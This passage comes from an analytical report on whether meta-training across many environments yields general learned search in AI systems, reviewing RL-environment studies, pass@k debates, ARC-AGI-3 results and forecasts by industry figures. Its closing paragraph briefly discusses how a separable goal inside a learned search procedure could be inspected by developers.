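| 2^(−20) | 20 | 10,486 | about 11,500 |

Giving a 50% chance to a bit that is certain adds 0.5 to the total error. The last row therefore allows about 23,000 such predictions on a perfectly predictable sequence, whereas the ideal predictor's total error could not exceed about 14. In the language used by Grau-Moya and colleagues, which has seven instructions, a weight of 2^(−20) corresponds to a program only about seven instructions long, if no other program prints the same thing. On their 256-symbol sequences, the total error can't exceed 512 whatever the network predicts, so the bound guarantees nothing for a task this rare.

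Li and Teng construct a predictor that comes close to the bound, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof. They start from the ideal predictor and choose a predictable sequence whose opening has probability q under the mixture. After that opening, they replace the next N predictions with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only in the fraction q of cases where the opening occurs, so the total added loss is at most qN. With η = 0.01 and q = 2^(−20), this allows 10,485 replacements, which add more than 5,200 to the error on that sequence. They prove that under the universal mixture, infinitely many tasks allow an error of this order for any η above zero.

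For any given task, the bound approaches the ideal as η shrinks, and more compute should shrink η. The bound therefore doesn't prove that scale will never be enough, though a defender of the structural reading could see it that way. But the compute needed could grow quickly with the length of a task's shortest program. Each extra bit halves the task's weight, so η has to halve to keep the second term the same. If η fell with compute as slowly as the self-play learners' excess loss on web text, halving it would take about 280 times the compute. That figure only illustrates how much compute the guarantee could require, because its exponent was measured for excess loss, not for η.

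The average error is much more favorable. Li and Teng prove that if tasks come up in testing as often as in training, the network's average error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η·ln 2, or about 0.007 here. A very large error on a one-in-a-million task hardly changes this average, so a model can do very well on a broad benchmark and still fail badly on some rare tasks.

Training also does not have to produce the worst case. The predictor in the proof fails exactly where one rare sequence becomes recognizable, and nothing suggests that gradient descent would produce such precisely placed errors. A network that has learned copying or counting from common tasks can also use those skills on rare ones, as the transfer to real text suggests. The theorem does not account for this because it covers any predictor with a small enough average loss. Researchers would have to test real networks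 to find out which rare tasks they fail on.

If researchers find a neglected family of tasks, they can give it more weight. If the family's combined weight is 2^(−20) and η is again 0.01, Li and Teng's bound on its average excess error is about 7,900. Devoting 10% of training to the family lowers the bound to about 3.2, provided the network comes equally close to the new mixture. This is a strong argument for targeted data, but someone has to notice the family first, which brings back the choice that universal training was supposed to avoid.

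Li and Teng also propose changing the objective, either to minimize the excess loss of whichever category of task is doing worst, or to minimize a higher power of each sequence's log loss so that very bad predictions count for more. With squared losses, the second term becomes proportional to the square root of η/w, with η now measured on the new loss. For η/w = 10,486, the square root is about 102. These are structural changes in the sense used here, but they don't require knowing in advance which individual tasks are rare.

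The architecture also matters, because part of η comes from what the network can represent, and longer training can't reduce that part.

### Prediction and search

Solomonoff induction is a kind of search, since it considers every program and keeps those that fit the data, but its goal is always to predict the next symbol. Finding a shorter route or designing a stronger bridge requires comparing possible actions by their results. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses universal prediction to forecast the rewards of each possible course of action, and adds a separate planning step that chooses the best one.

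The trained networks have no such planning step. A self-play learner can predict text, images and melodies, so it has some of the breadth that general learned search requires. It can also learn a new rule, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input. But those examples have to contain correct answers, whereas a system given a goal has only a way to judge answers and must find one itself. The learner also can't work longer on a harder problem unless it has learned to write out intermediate steps.

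Training on programs could still teach search indirectly, because some programs search and a network has to predict what they print. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every line of play can be quite short, so the ideal mixture gives it far more weight than its difficulty would suggest. But no computer could run it to the end, and its moves would never appear in data from programs stopped after 1,000 steps. Cowsik and colleagues similarly note that brute force could solve Go given unlimited compute. Generating the training data requires time limits, which tend to remove the programs whose output is hardest to predict without searching.

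The self-play system searches for programs during training. The generator proposes programs, the reward scores them, and the better ones shape later proposals. But people wrote that loop and set its goal, and the learner trains only on the bytes the programs print.

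## Language models trained on many environments

The networks trained on random programs learned new tasks from examples that contained correct answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need such examples. A language model reads a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, which a program scores. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the ones that scored well.

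Training a language model on enough kinds of problem becomes meta-training. The outer loop is the training across problems, and the inner loop is the model's written reasoning on a single problem. In that reasoning, the model can propose a candidate solution, check it against the stated conditions and try another. If this habit raised scores on Sudoku, sorting and route-finding, training would reinforce it more than tricks that work on only one of them. Of the systems discussed here, these models come closest to general learned search, because they take the goal from the problem statement and can reason for longer on harder problems.

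It is also the hardest case to interpret. Raventós and colleagues could list every task their transformer had trained on, but a language model's pretraining data includes Sudoku guides, textbook chapters on graph algorithms and many solved exercises. An environment held out of reinforcement learning may therefore be covered in that data, and a higher score on it may mean only that the model has become better at using what it learned in pretraining.

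### Four hundred problem generators

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 environments by hand for *RLVE*. Each has a template for the problem text, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that scores answers. In the sorting environment, higher difficulty means a longer list, and an answer with x of N numbers in the right place scores (x/N)^10. An answer with eight out of ten right scores about 0.11, so a near miss gets only a little credit.

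The model can't run code, but the environment can, and often the environment only has to check an answer, so it can pose problems that it couldn't solve itself. For an integration problem, the generator constructs a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The scoring program differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with that derivative. In another environment, the model must find a path that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once. The generator draws such a path first and then adds other edges to hide it.

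Difficulty adapts separately in each environment:

1. An environment starts at difficulty 0.
2. For each new problem, the system picks an environment at random, then a difficulty from that environment's current range.
3. The model makes 16 attempts at the problem.
4. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest difficulty in the range (128 by default), the system checks its accuracy there. If at least 90% were correct, the range extends upward by one level.
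5. The range covers at most four levels, so the easiest problems eventually drop out.

The learning algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same problem, so the system discards any problem on which all 16 get the same score. Sorting problems from a fixed, easy range stopped being useful once the model mastered them, while a very wide range contained too many problems of the wrong difficulty.

Zeng and colleagues then trained on 256 environments together. After 400 steps, the highest difficulty reached varied from 0 to 12 between environments. Training with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment covered all of those levels but gave worse results for every model. Cowsik and colleagues' random programs had also provided coverage without the right frequencies, and had also failed.

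### One environment or 256

To measure the effect of the number of environments, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 at random and generated 50 test problems from each. They built nested training collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest. The smallest contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and the third added 12 more, including shortest paths and logical satisfiability.

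They trained four models on each collection. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had only been pretrained, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already been trained with reinforcement learning. All four models' accuracy on the held-out environments rose with each larger collection.

A single environment can generate unlimited problems, and the training setup was the same in every run. Zeng and colleagues conclude that more data from the same environment doesn't substitute for more environments. This is good evidence that breadth helps, though the comparison starts from multiplication alone, which is poor preparation for a test full of puzzles and graph problems. The collections also grew in one fixed order. Sixteen carefully chosen environments might do as well as 256 random ones. In Jackson and colleagues' experiment, five hand-designed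 levels beat 64 random ones.

A tighter comparison comes from Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. They kept the total at 20,000 problems and varied only how many environments those came from. One version of Qwen3-8B trained entirely on induction, which means writing a function that fits given inputs and outputs. The other got 5,000 induction problems and 5,000 from each of three further environments:

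- Abduction gives a function and an output, and asks for an input that produces it.
- Deduction gives a function and an input, and asks for the output.
- Fuzzing gives a function and a test, and asks for a valid input that makes the test fail.

The mixture did better on mathematics, which neither version had practiced. On new coding problems, it was slightly worse with one attempt and better with ten. Increasing the number of ordinary coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 had brought little improvement. Four environments are very few, but the gain here can't come from a larger number of problems.

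Training on many environments also helped a model that had nearly stopped improving. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already received more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average on six public benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 of Zeng and colleagues' environments raised it by 3.37 points.

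### The shape of the curve

The scale reading holds only if the gains continue as environments are added. Zeng and colleagues' results provide little evidence on this, because the last increase in the size of their collections adds 240 environments and the first adds only three. Even if both increases raised accuracy equally, each environment added in the last would have contributed one-eightieth as much as each added in the first.

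In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) went further by automatically converting programming-contest problems into environments. With a fixed training budget, average performance on five public benchmarks kept rising as they increased the number of environments from 8 to 64, 512 and 2,739. They describe the gains as incremental. The table compares the full system with training on other data, using the average score on those benchmarks.

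| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| 7,500 mathematics problems | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| 103,000 mathematics problems | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| RLVE environments | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SCALER, 2,739 environments | 40.2% | 54.3% |

Training on a few thousand ordinary mathematics problems produces most of the improvement over the untrained model. Three of the five benchmarks test mathematics, which favors those datasets, but the result still suggests that much of the early gain does not depend much on the number of environments. SCALER's lead over RLVE is also hard to attribute to the number of environments alone, since the two systems adjust difficulty and select environments differently.

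In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report diminishing returns from adding training environments for agents that use software tools. They generated 85 environments, such as simulated shops and travel services, and trained models on 50, 75 or all 85. Performance on a public tool-use benchmark rose with each increase, but by less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. They suggest that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. The simpler explanation is that the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every environment were equally useful, the second increase would bring 40% of the first one's gain, so a smaller gain doesn't by itself show diminishing returns.

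The training also combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitating worked examples raised the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 33.5% to 44.25%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.5%. A rival model trained on 526 environments scored only 40.75%. At 8 billion parameters, however, a model trained on another rival's 191 environments scored 51.9%, above EnvFactory's 49%. Environment counts are not comparable across projects, because an environment can be anything from a rich simulated service to a minor variation on one.

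Which environments come next may matter more. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies existing environments to target an agent's weaknesses. The system uses the agent's successes and failures to diagnose a fault, changes the environment, and runs the agent again to check that the new version is challenging but solvable. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the system might hide the mug in a closed drawer so that the agent has to look for it. It keeps the original success check.

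On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the agent fixed 47.7% without any training environments. After training on 300 environments, it fixed 54.8% with targeted ones, 52.1% with unmodified ones and 50.4% with ones from an automatic generator. Scores were still rising with targeted environments when they had flattened with the others. The 2.7-point gap between targeted and unmodified environments is about one standard deviation between runs in Huang and colleagues' main comparison. But targeted environments also gave better results with all four models they tried, so chance is a less likely explanation.

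None of those models' weights changed. The system distilled the agent's experience into short written instructions, 15 by the end, which the agent consulted on new bugs. The curve is therefore evidence about choosing experience, and only indirectly about meta-training. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, on household tasks in a text-based world called ALFWorld. Environments targeted at the agent's weaknesses raised success on familiar types of task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but success on held-out types did not improve, going from 89.6% to 88.8%.

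### How new are the held-out environments?

Zeng and colleagues chose their 50 test environments at random from the same 400, and several have a close relative in the training set. For example, CountdownClose, DoubleStackSorting and SkyscraperPuzzle are in the test set, and their respective relatives CountdownEqual, SingleStackSorting and SkyscraperSumPuzzle are in the training set. A larger training collection is more likely to contain such relatives, so near-duplicates may explain part of the rising curve. Separate results for test environments with and without a relative would show how much.

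| Study | Training environments | Test | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Up to 256 types of written problem | 50 other types from the same collection | Same format, with some close relatives |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | Four kinds of question about code | New coding problems and mathematics | Coding is close; mathematics is a different subject but common in pretraining |
| Xu and colleagues (SCALER) | Up to 2,739 converted contest problems | Public mathematics, knowledge and reasoning tests | Different problems, mostly in familiar subjects |
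| Xu and colleagues (EnvFactory) | Up to 85 simulated services with tools | Public tool-use tests | Different tasks but the same kind of interaction |
| Huang and colleagues | Modified tasks from existing benchmarks | Other tasks from the same benchmarks | Same environment, though some ALFWorld task types are new |

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its rules: what the agent can do, how the world responds, and what the agent observes. Changing only the goal, the starting position or the success check gives a new task in the same environment. The paper treats two environments as different only if at least one way of acting would produce different records of observations, actions and feedback in the two.

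By that standard, RLVE's 400 environments look more like 400 tasks in one environment, because in each the model reads a question, writes one answer and gets a score. EnvFactory's environments differ more deeply, since they have different tools and data. RLVE's breadth is still useful for learning to solve stated problems, but unlike the in-context agent AdA, a model trained on it gets no practice at discovering unfamiliar rules by acting. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent needs exposure to many sets of rules before it can learn how to adapt to new ones. Their position paper offers a definition and an argument but doesn't test the claim.

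### One attempt or many

The main objection to all this evidence is that reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

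Suppose a model solves each of two test problems 5% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Training has made the model nine times as good on a single attempt, but it has also lost a problem it could once solve.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while success within 256 attempts fell. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning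 on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one attempt with correct reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already among those the base model would produce, because the base model assigned them high probability. That analysis used only two competition problems, and the pass@k results are much stronger evidence.

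According to Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning amortizes the search that a model and a checker could already do by repeated sampling. That is very useful when no checker is available, but it isn't a new way of searching. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did raise its success rate at every number of samples (k), even large k, so the limit came from the training method, not the size of the network.

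Yue and colleagues confine their claim to current methods. Their models had trained on fixed sets of problems within a single field, and they did not test training on hundreds of environments. Zeng and colleagues' experiment can't resolve Yue and colleagues' objection, because it gave each model only one attempt at each held-out problem, so the rising curve could reflect reliability alone. Repeating the experiment with the same nested collections and hundreds of attempts per problem, before and after training, would address the objection directly. Sancaktar and colleagues found higher success within ten attempts, which hints that breadth counteracts the narrowing, but ten attempts are too few to show whether a model can solve a problem at all.

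### Problems the model could never solve

The strongest reply from 2025 uses a problem family that the model almost certainly hadn't seen. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles from the same family, it solved them all.

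The original model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. In practice, the model had acquired a procedure it previously lacked, although its original success rate can't have been exactly zero, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct program.

Ordinary RLVR had failed on these puzzles because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, with the rate of complete solutions still below 1%, but the model could now find one occasionally. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

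The repair changed the reward without increasing model size or the number of environments, so it supports the structural reading. Changing the training data can sometimes work too. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that changing only the data, not the algorithm, allowed learning to carry over to harder tasks that the model previously couldn't solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for ordering problems by difficulty. Many of RLVE's environments already combine partial credit with gradually increasing difficulty, so they might teach new procedures too.

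The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may also be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces it to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, and it loses the rarer approaches that sometimes worked. The paper proposes a way to preserve them, but notes that this doesn't add solutions the base model never had.

Other replies concern new combinations of old skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) links problems so that each requires the answer to the one before. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Greater reliability on individual steps could also explain these gains. If the three steps succeed independently, the smaller model's gain only requires accuracy on each step to rise from 74% to 89%.

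Solutions are easier to examine in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, recorded the structure of each solution. (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) splits into two equal halves, while 8 − (2 × (7 − 3)) nests each operation inside the last. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and used structures they had not practiced, but they remained weak on expressions nested to the right, like the second example. Pass@k doesn't measure such differences because it counts successes regardless of how the model achieved them.

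*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills when the model had first learned the component skills, and otherwise only amplified what the model could already do. So the two sides may both be right, but about different models.

Results are weakest on problems that need a new kind of solution, and those problems matter most for general learned search. In *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But when the familiar method no longer worked and the model needed a different one, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. In one case where the base model had done unusually well, training lowered its accuracy.

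Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in models that wrote programs to simulate a bouncing ball. Models trained on rotating containers and on rotating objects made progress on problems that combined the two. They did much worse when special starting conditions made the ball repeat its path forever, which required a different kind of solution. The models were small and trained on only a few problem families, so their failures don't show how a much larger model would do with broader training.

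## What each reading predicts for future frontier systems

Most of these experiments used small models, so they don't show what much broader training would do for a much larger model. Only a few companies can afford to find out, and they publish little about how they train. But several people who build or test frontier systems have made forecasts, and in 2026 a set of puzzle games without instructions partly tested them.

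### The forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for scale in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026). He compares reinforcement learning today with GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model that trained on a narrow body of literary text and generalized poorly to other text. Generalization appeared only with GPT-2, which trained on pages from across the web. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. "I think then we're going to increasingly get generalization," Amodei says.

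Patel asked why companies build environments to teach a model to use Slack if it can learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is generalization and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. He recalled giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem.

His view involves more than scale. He lists seven things that matter in training, including compute, data and breadth, but also an objective that keeps working at larger scale and methods that keep training numerically stable. Those last two are structure in this report's sense, so his view amounts to saying that current designs already have enough structure.

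Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, expect a similar jump, to "strong few-shot, task-agnostic abilities capable of quickly adapting to entirely new tasks", once models train on thousands of diverse environments. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. They estimate that raising the compute for reinforcement learning a thousandfold, to roughly what labs spend on pretraining, would require tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years, if models repeated each one as often as R1 did. To create enough tasks, they propose having models rebuild existing software from a specification and scoring each copy by whether it behaves like the original.

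Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it stands to gain if people believe the forecast. Still, they doubt that rebuilding software would be enough for full automation. They expect the resulting systems to be worse than humans at management and at planning outside software.

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, takes the structural side in another interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he says. He compares a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student practices for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that companies choose training environments with benchmarks in mind. That would explain why a model can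 do very well on a hard test but alternate between the same two mistakes when asked to fix a bug.

He doesn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later said scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing. He declined to tell Patel what he thinks it is, so that half of his forecast can't be tested.

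François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, also expects a limit. In the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." On the Lightcone podcast, he discussed replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs, which is the aim of his company, Ndea.

Amodei and Sutskever agree that models need far more data than people do, but they disagree about why. Amodei suggests that evolution gave people a head start and that pretraining is partly a substitute for evolution, so the inefficiency probably doesn't matter. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may simply have a better learning algorithm. This is a good argument that people didn't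 inherit abilities specialized for these subjects, but they could have inherited more general ones, such as ways of handling objects, causes and plans, that they later used in mathematics.

### Where the predictions differ

The forecasters didn't propose specific tests, but their views suggest some.

| What to watch | Scale reading | Structural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to unrelated problem families as training environments are added | Keeps rising, even in families far from any training environment | Levels off, with most gains in families close to the training environments |
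| Failures just outside the training range | Shrink as models get larger and training gets broader | Move outward with the range but remain |
| Software written to help a model with one kind of task | Adds less with each generation of models | Keeps adding a lot on every new kind of task |
| Weight updates during use | Unnecessary, since models learn enough from context | Necessary for skills that take a long time to learn |
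| Longer search at run time | Improves results on unfamiliar problems too | Improves results mainly on familiar kinds of problem |

Some of these results would be less decisive than they look. For example, Sutskever wants to train models with a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. That is a structural change, but he says that anything it achieves is possible without it, only more slowly. If the missing ingredients are all like this, the two readings disagree only about how much time and compute the same results would take.

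### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that is relevant to most of the table. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built 135 small games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of colored cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to make the games different from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This is a stricter standard than drawing test environments at random from the same collection, as RLVE did. The 110 private games also use mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that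 at least two of them solved completely.

The score measures efficiency. On each level it is

(h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed on first meeting the game, and a is the number the AI needed. There is a cap on the credit for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first contributes only one-fifteenth. A model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

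In March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The table shows later results. In the standard setup, the model can carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the system condenses the history when it grows too long.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
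| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figure is from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*; the September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; and the last three rows are from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

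These scores rule out the strongest structural position, that systems built around large neural networks cannot work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so whatever kept scores below 1% in March was not a permanent limit on such systems.

The scores do not show that scale removed it. OpenAI has not explained what changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and a new architecture or training method would support the structural reading. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, is disappointed that so little is known about how the system works. He has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he feels vindicated because Astra writes them. In one game, Astra kept compact notes on the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms,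 and used them to plan its moves. But this habit vindicates the structural reading only if OpenAI had to design for it, and is a success for scale if Astra picked it up from broad training.

### Did the models train on similar games?

A lab can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that labs may have used this method, deliberately or not, to train models on puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests. Those tests encode colors as numbers. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the right colors even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code.

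The private games differ from the public ones partly to prevent this, but a lab that generated a wide enough variety of games could still have covered most of their mechanics. If OpenAI did so, the private games were not really out-of-distribution for Astra, and its score would show what dense coverage can achieve. That would still be an impressive case of meta-training, much like AdA, but it would provide little evidence about problems for which nobody had generated practice material.

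Researchers also disagree about which ability the games measure. *ARC-AGI-3* holds that reading the grids was not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers added a harness, meaning software that manages what a model sees, remembers and does. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. One game isn't enough to settle this, particularly since a harness may also help a model make sense of what it sees. If perception was the main obstacle, the rise in scores is weaker evidence about search than it seems.

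The next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, may help distinguish the readings. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Scores at launch will be more informative than scores eight months later, because labs will have had no chance to practice. High scores at launch would be strong evidence for scale, but low scores will be only weak evidence for a structural limit, since designers naturally pick tasks that current models fail.

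### The gap between setups

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% or 100% depending on what it can remember. The squared score may exaggerate this gap. A model would score about 70% if it solved every level but took 19% more actions than the human. The overall score doesn't show whether Astra failed some levels or solved them all less efficiently.

OpenAI had seen the effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on the simple ARC-AGI-3 games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this apparent failure of transfer to lost memory. The model's scores tripled after OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

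So some of the ability the model seemed to lack was already in its weights, but the standard setup kept the model from using it. As with the networks that learned scrambled digits, memory design mattered a lot, so in a sense the finding is structural. But the adapter contains nothing specific to any particular game, so the result doesn't support the prediction that models will always need task-specific help.

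The gap also makes the evidence on run-time search harder to interpret. In the standard setup, ARC Prize found that raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum improved its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. Some of that gain may have come from reconstructing reasoning that the model had lost after its previous move. With the adapter, the score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% at all four effort levels from medium to maximum. Those scores left almost no room for improvement, so they don't show that longer reasoning had stopped being useful.

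More effort also cut the cost of the standard runs from $48,000 to about $26,000. The model thought more before each move and needed fewer moves. It seems to have replaced trial and error in the game with thinking, which is closer to planning than trying more moves would be.

### Do models need to learn during use?

Recent ARC competitions suggest that models no longer need to update their weights for short tasks. Leading entries in 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, which updates a network's weights on each new puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored only 24% on the second ARC test.

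The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) instead try a few actions to test a guess about the rules. They then record the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts in files that remain when the model's context fills up. They don't train any weights on the test games. One submission loads new weights partway through, but reinforcement learning had produced them beforehand. The best submissions scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2.

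This favors Amodei's view that models learn well within their context, though the games are a mild test because people can finish most of them in a few minutes. Sutskever imagines learning that takes much longer. His example is a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little and learns to be a doctor or a programmer on the job. Notes may not be enough for that student, because a person who has practiced medicine for ten years knows much that they could never write down. A benchmark that lasted weeks would test the prediction better.

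ARC-AGI-3 provides even less evidence about failures just outside the training range, because people outside the labs don't know what that range is. A lab could train successive models on problems up to a fixed difficulty and publish how accuracy falls at each level above it. If the decline became less steep with every generation, without changes in design, that would be strong evidence for the scale reading.

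### Search in the weights and search around them

A frontier system can search in three places. The model can compare possibilities inside the network while producing a single token, although its number of layers limits how far it can look ahead, as in the graph experiments. It can also propose and check solutions in its written reasoning, which its weights have been trained to do. Finally, programs written by people can run many copies of the model, test their answers and combine the best ones.

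Frieder's system for the second ARC test belongs mostly in the last group. Independent agents write programs that might solve a puzzle and test them in separate workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Like repeated sampling, this can solve a problem that each agent would usually fail to solve alone. The system as a whole searches, but it would do so even if each agent only made good guesses.

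Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model identifies the objects in the grid and writes the rules of the game as a program. The model checks the program against everything that has happened so far, then uses it to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reached 99% on the public games without changing any weights. This figure is slightly inflated because they reran the games with weaker scores using Fable 5 and kept the better score.

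*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) gives some idea of how much the model and the harness each contribute. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 85.1% in the paper's harness, where an older model, GPT-5.5, scored 50.2%. Adding the harness therefore raised Sol's score by about 72 points, while replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol inside the harness raised the score by about 35. These gains aren't separate shares of the result, because the harness helps only a language model that can write and correct a model of the game.

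The same researchers had earlier used six specialized agents, with 1,821 lines of role instructions and a separate 4,690-line engine. They replaced all this with one agent and a 50-line description of the method. Some of the removed code moved into their general framework, but the change suggests that a strong model needs less detailed direction.

Scores on the public games can be misleading because a program that replays recorded human moves gets 100% on them. The harness that greatly helped Opus 4.6 on one game left it at 0% on another. The structural reading predicts this uneven transfer, since people had supplied a procedure that fitted some games and not others.

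Two months after the NVIDIA result, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games in the standard setup. Task-specific harnesses can now add much less on this benchmark, as the scale reading predicts. But some of the search procedure may have moved from the harness into the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that labs will absorb the best harness ideas into their models, citing written reasoning, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1. Astra's symbolic notes resemble those that Schema makes a model write. If OpenAI trained Astra to work this way, the search is now in the weights, but people found the method first. A better sign of general learned search would be a model that developed an effective search method in a field where nobody had built a harness.

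### Consequences for alignment

If training produced one general search procedure that takes its goal as an input, as johnswentworth expected, the search skill and the goal would be partly separate. Developers who found where the goal enters could check it before deploying the model, or change it while keeping the skill. Finding that place would be hard. Saparov and colleagues identified a search algorithm inside a six-layer transformer, but that network only found routes through graphs.

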